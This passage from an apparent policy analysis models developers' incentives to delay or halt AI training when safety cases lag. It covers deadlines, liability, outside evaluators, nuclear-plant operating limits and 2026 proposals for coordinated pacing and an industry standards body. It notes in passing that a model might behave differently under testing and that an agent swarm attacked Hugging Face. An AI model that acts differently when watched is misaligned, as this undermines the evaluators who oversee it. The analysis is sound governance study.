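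Suppose the rule also sets a deadline, allowing 40 days under interim safeguards and then requiring a halt until the case is complete. A developer that finishes on day 30 still loses 6 units. One that finishes on day 50 loses 18 units, 8 in the first 40 days and 10 during the halt, compared with 10 in total without the deadline.

The disadvantage is that reviewers come under the most pressure just before the deadline, when approving a weak case saves the company a full unit a day. A deadline therefore works best if someone outside the company must approve the case, or at least any extension.

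### What pushes the other way

OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra before it had finished investigating, whereas the model would predict that it kept quiet until its safeguards were ready. OpenAI had read its halt clause narrowly enough to continue some work, so the announcement set it back much less than a full halt would have. The benefit to its reputation may also have made openness worthwhile.

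Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this can work through recruitment. He asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead the other companies about the practice's importance. Reputation also rewards only what outsiders can see, so a company gets credit for announcing a pause but no blame for quietly postponing a test.

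Liability can deter some delays that reputation does not. Suppose a 20-day delay carries a 1% chance of an accident that does 5,000 units of damage to other people. The expected damage is 50 units, more than the 20 the developer saves. If courts would make the developer pay in full, it should declare the crossing at once. But if paying 1,000 units would bankrupt it, its own expected cost is only 10, and the delay is still profitable. thezvi similarly argues that some interference with other people's systems during training might be acceptable if OpenAI could and did pay for all of it, but that unbounded damage is very different.

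Liability can also discourage testing, because a written record of a warning could help a plaintiff prove negligence. In his November essay, Amodei argued that the law should preserve existing liability and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from it. Required tests would complement liability, because a company couldn't avoid creating the record by not testing.

Outside evaluators make it harder to conceal a delay. If their access to test results raises the chance of discovery from 25% to 80%, the penalty needed to deter a 20-day delay under the halt rule falls from 80 units to 25. Evaluators need dated results as well as the final report to establish when staff first saw a sign.

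Outside evaluators also need to be able to publish what they find. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was withheld, but they might not learn when an employee first raised the alarm.

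Early preparation reduces the reason to delay. If a developer has done 20 of the 30 days' work before the first sign appears, it loses 10 units under a halt instead of 30, and it can save at most 10 by putting off the determination. A halt rule rewards this preparation more than interim safeguards do, saving the developer 20 units rather than 4. If the model has an even chance of crossing the threshold, the expected savings are 10 and 2 units, so a developer would spend 5 units on preparation under the halt rule but not under interim safeguards.

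Individual managers may have different incentives from the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's September guidelines call for holding a training run's leaders accountable, including in their performance reviews, for its safety case and the response to any incident. This could help if reviewers give credit for stopping a run for good reason, but if they mainly count incidents, managers have another reason not to record them.

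### How American nuclear plants limit temporary operation

American nuclear plants may keep running temporarily after a safeguard fails, but must shut down if it isn't restored in time. A plant's licence includes "limiting conditions for operation", which specify the equipment that must work while the reactor is running. For many failures, the licence also sets a completion time within which the operator must restore the equipment.

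One example is the rule for emergency diesel generators, which power the safety systems if the plant loses electricity from the grid. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a plant with one of its two generators out of service may run for 72 hours. As interim safeguards, staff must check the supply from the grid within an hour and every eight hours after that, and establish within 24 hours that the remaining generator doesn't have the same fault.

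If operators haven't restored the generator after 72 hours, they must take the reactor out of power operation within the next 6 hours and bring it to a cold shutdown within 36. If both generators fail, they have 2 hours to restore one before they must start shutting down. The time allowed therefore depends on how much protection remains.

The operator needs the commission's permission to take more time. The commission has approved 14 days for a single generator at some plants, typically with an extra source of backup power. It also allows some operators to calculate a longer limit by an approved method, up to 30 days.

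The clock starts when staff discover the problem, which would reward an operator for not looking. To counter this, the specifications require routine tests, including starting each diesel generator about every 31 days. The commission has also told its inspectors that equipment is either operable or inoperable, with no state in between. A company that "cannot rule out" that its model has crossed a threshold would have no such clear category, unless the rule treated doubt as a crossing.

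OpenAI's September guidelines contain a small rule of the same kind. IT之家 reports that if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time allowed, the affected run should pause automatically. None of the rules in the first table makes pausing the default when a safety case is unfinished.

The comparison with nuclear power fails in several respects. A reactor has an approved safety case before it starts, and the completion time applies when one known part is temporarily out of service, usually while another can still do the job. A developer whose model crosses a new threshold has no earlier approval to return to. It may have to invent the missing safeguard, and nobody can say in advance whether that will take three days or three months.

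The nuclear limits also draw on decades of data about how often generators fail and how long repairs take. An AI regulator would have to set a deadline with far less evidence. Safe models might go unused if the deadline were too short, while one that was too long would mainly give official approval to a period of danger.

Unlike a diesel generator, a model might change its behaviour because someone is testing it. A halted model still needs security, just as a shut-down reactor still needs cooling, but thieves could copy the model and run it elsewhere, which they can't do with a reactor. A shutdown costs a power company revenue but doesn't put it behind its competitors technologically, whereas an AI developer may fear that its competitors will overtake it during a halt.

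The structure of the rule carries over to AI. A deadline starts running at a defined event, the company has interim duties until it expires, and the company must then stop unless someone outside it grants more time. A 40-day deadline of this kind would give the AI developer in the model a much stronger reason to finish its safety case, without requiring a halt at the first sign of doubt.

### When a competitor continues

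So far, the model has included only one developer. Suppose it now has a rival, and that 10 of the 30 units a developer loses by halting come from the delay itself and 20 from customers and market position that pass to the rival. Suppose also that each company that continues imposes an expected loss of 8 units on both, because a serious accident at either could bring damage, lawsuits and emergency regulation. The table shows the result for one developer.

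| | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | −10 | −38 |
| Developer continues | +12 | −16 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. But each loses 16 units if both continue and only 10 if both halt. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports Anthropic's argument that a unilateral pause is hard to sustain. It gives much weaker support to the idea that a company cannot take any precautions alone, because a company would lose 6 units from interim safeguards, compared with 30 from a pause.

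Competition can also weaken the rules themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors, as several companies do, could let the whole industry lower its standards over time.

An exception for careless competitors has the same weakness. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each developer assess how fast it can safely advance with its current processes and promise not to go faster. The promise would no longer apply if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Without the requirement for evidence, a company could always claim that its rival was less cautious.

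### The 2026 proposals for coordinated pacing

By August 2026, companies and researchers were looking for ways to slow down together. Axios reported that the frontier companies had all adopted the term "pacing" and joined in signing a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter called for government support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

"Pacing" has at least two meanings. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used it to mean that developers take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He wrote that this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. A developer could proceed under Amodei's definition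 once its evidence was good enough, but under the AI Futures Project's definition a government could make it wait even if its safety case were ready.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a capable one might misbehave, but he argues that current models provide plenty of such evidence. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and they used that time to improve alignment. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

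Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training processes, commitments and incidents. He compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

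In the two-company model, evaluators matter because a developer will halt only if it can tell whether its rival has halted. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. But verification doesn't remove the 12-unit gain from continuing while the rival halts. The companies also need a penalty, or a rule that releases both from the agreement when one breaks it.

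A company could slow down conditionally without making an agreement. thezvi suggested in September that Anthropic hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone else caught up with Anthropic. This would reward OpenAI for waiting. Because antitrust law made a public commitment risky, thezvi wanted Anthropic to do this without announcing it. But a rival can't rely on restraint that nobody has promised, and may mistake it for an ordinary delay.

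#### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before its general release. A government agency, or third parties it approved, would test models and audit companies. Authorities could block a release, or stop training and internal use, if a model posed an unacceptable risk to society. They could also stop training or deployment if a model reached a set level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement.

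These powers would fill several of the gaps shown in the first table. An outside body could overrule the developer, and internal use would need its own assessment. thezvi supports independent audits but asks who would carry them out and who would decide what a risk assessment must contain. He doubts that any requirement for risk reports could keep a determined company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, much as OpenAI did.

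The remaining principle is a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After training a much more capable model, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also keep people involved in development and give them time for more extensive tests.

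If research on the next model accounts for 40% of the daily unit, a developer would lose 24 units during a 60-day wait, 36 during a 90-day wait, and 5.6 during the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out. A safety case that takes 30 days would be ready before either of the longer waits ended, but 16 days after the 14-day wait ended.

In the model, a fixed wait removes two of the developer's incentives. The developer gains nothing by delaying a determination about a dangerous capability, since the wait doesn't depend on one, and has no reason to rush the safety case. However, the wait begins only when training ends and applies only after a large gain in capability. A developer could avoid triggering it by keeping an AI system in training or advancing in several smaller steps. The law would therefore need to measure the combined gain from those steps and set a date from which a system counts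 as trained, even if its developer is still improving it.

Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes developers can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, competition isn't his only reason for continuing, and even a perfect international agreement wouldn't change his mind.

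Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were being poorly received outside Anthropic. US AI legislation had largely stalled, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected this to change when the Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Even if they passed a bill, the White House could resist it.

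#### A joint standards body

Meanwhile, companies were trying to set common rules without waiting for a law. In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body backed by the US government. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

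The planned organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would have no government oversight, although the companies had first wanted federal oversight (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

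According to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

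SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and accredit auditors. The group planning it hadn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that the Center had enough resources.

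A joint body could address several problems in the model by defining the first credible sign in the same way for every member, setting one deadline for finishing a safety case, and accrediting auditors to check both dates. Common standards would also make safety cases easier to compare. OpenAI made this argument for international standards in September, when it called for shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

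SAFA's list of planned functions doesn't include a deadline or the power to stop a training run. The comparison with FINRA is also incomplete. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA, and American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, whereas a company that disliked a SAFA decision could presumably leave.

Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them once their models reached the relevant capability. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to new competitors, particularly developers of open models, who may have little say in writing them. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. If Meta stays out, SAFA's members could face a large competitor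 that hasn't accepted their deadlines, so they would find it hardest to keep the agreement in the situations where a halt was most important.
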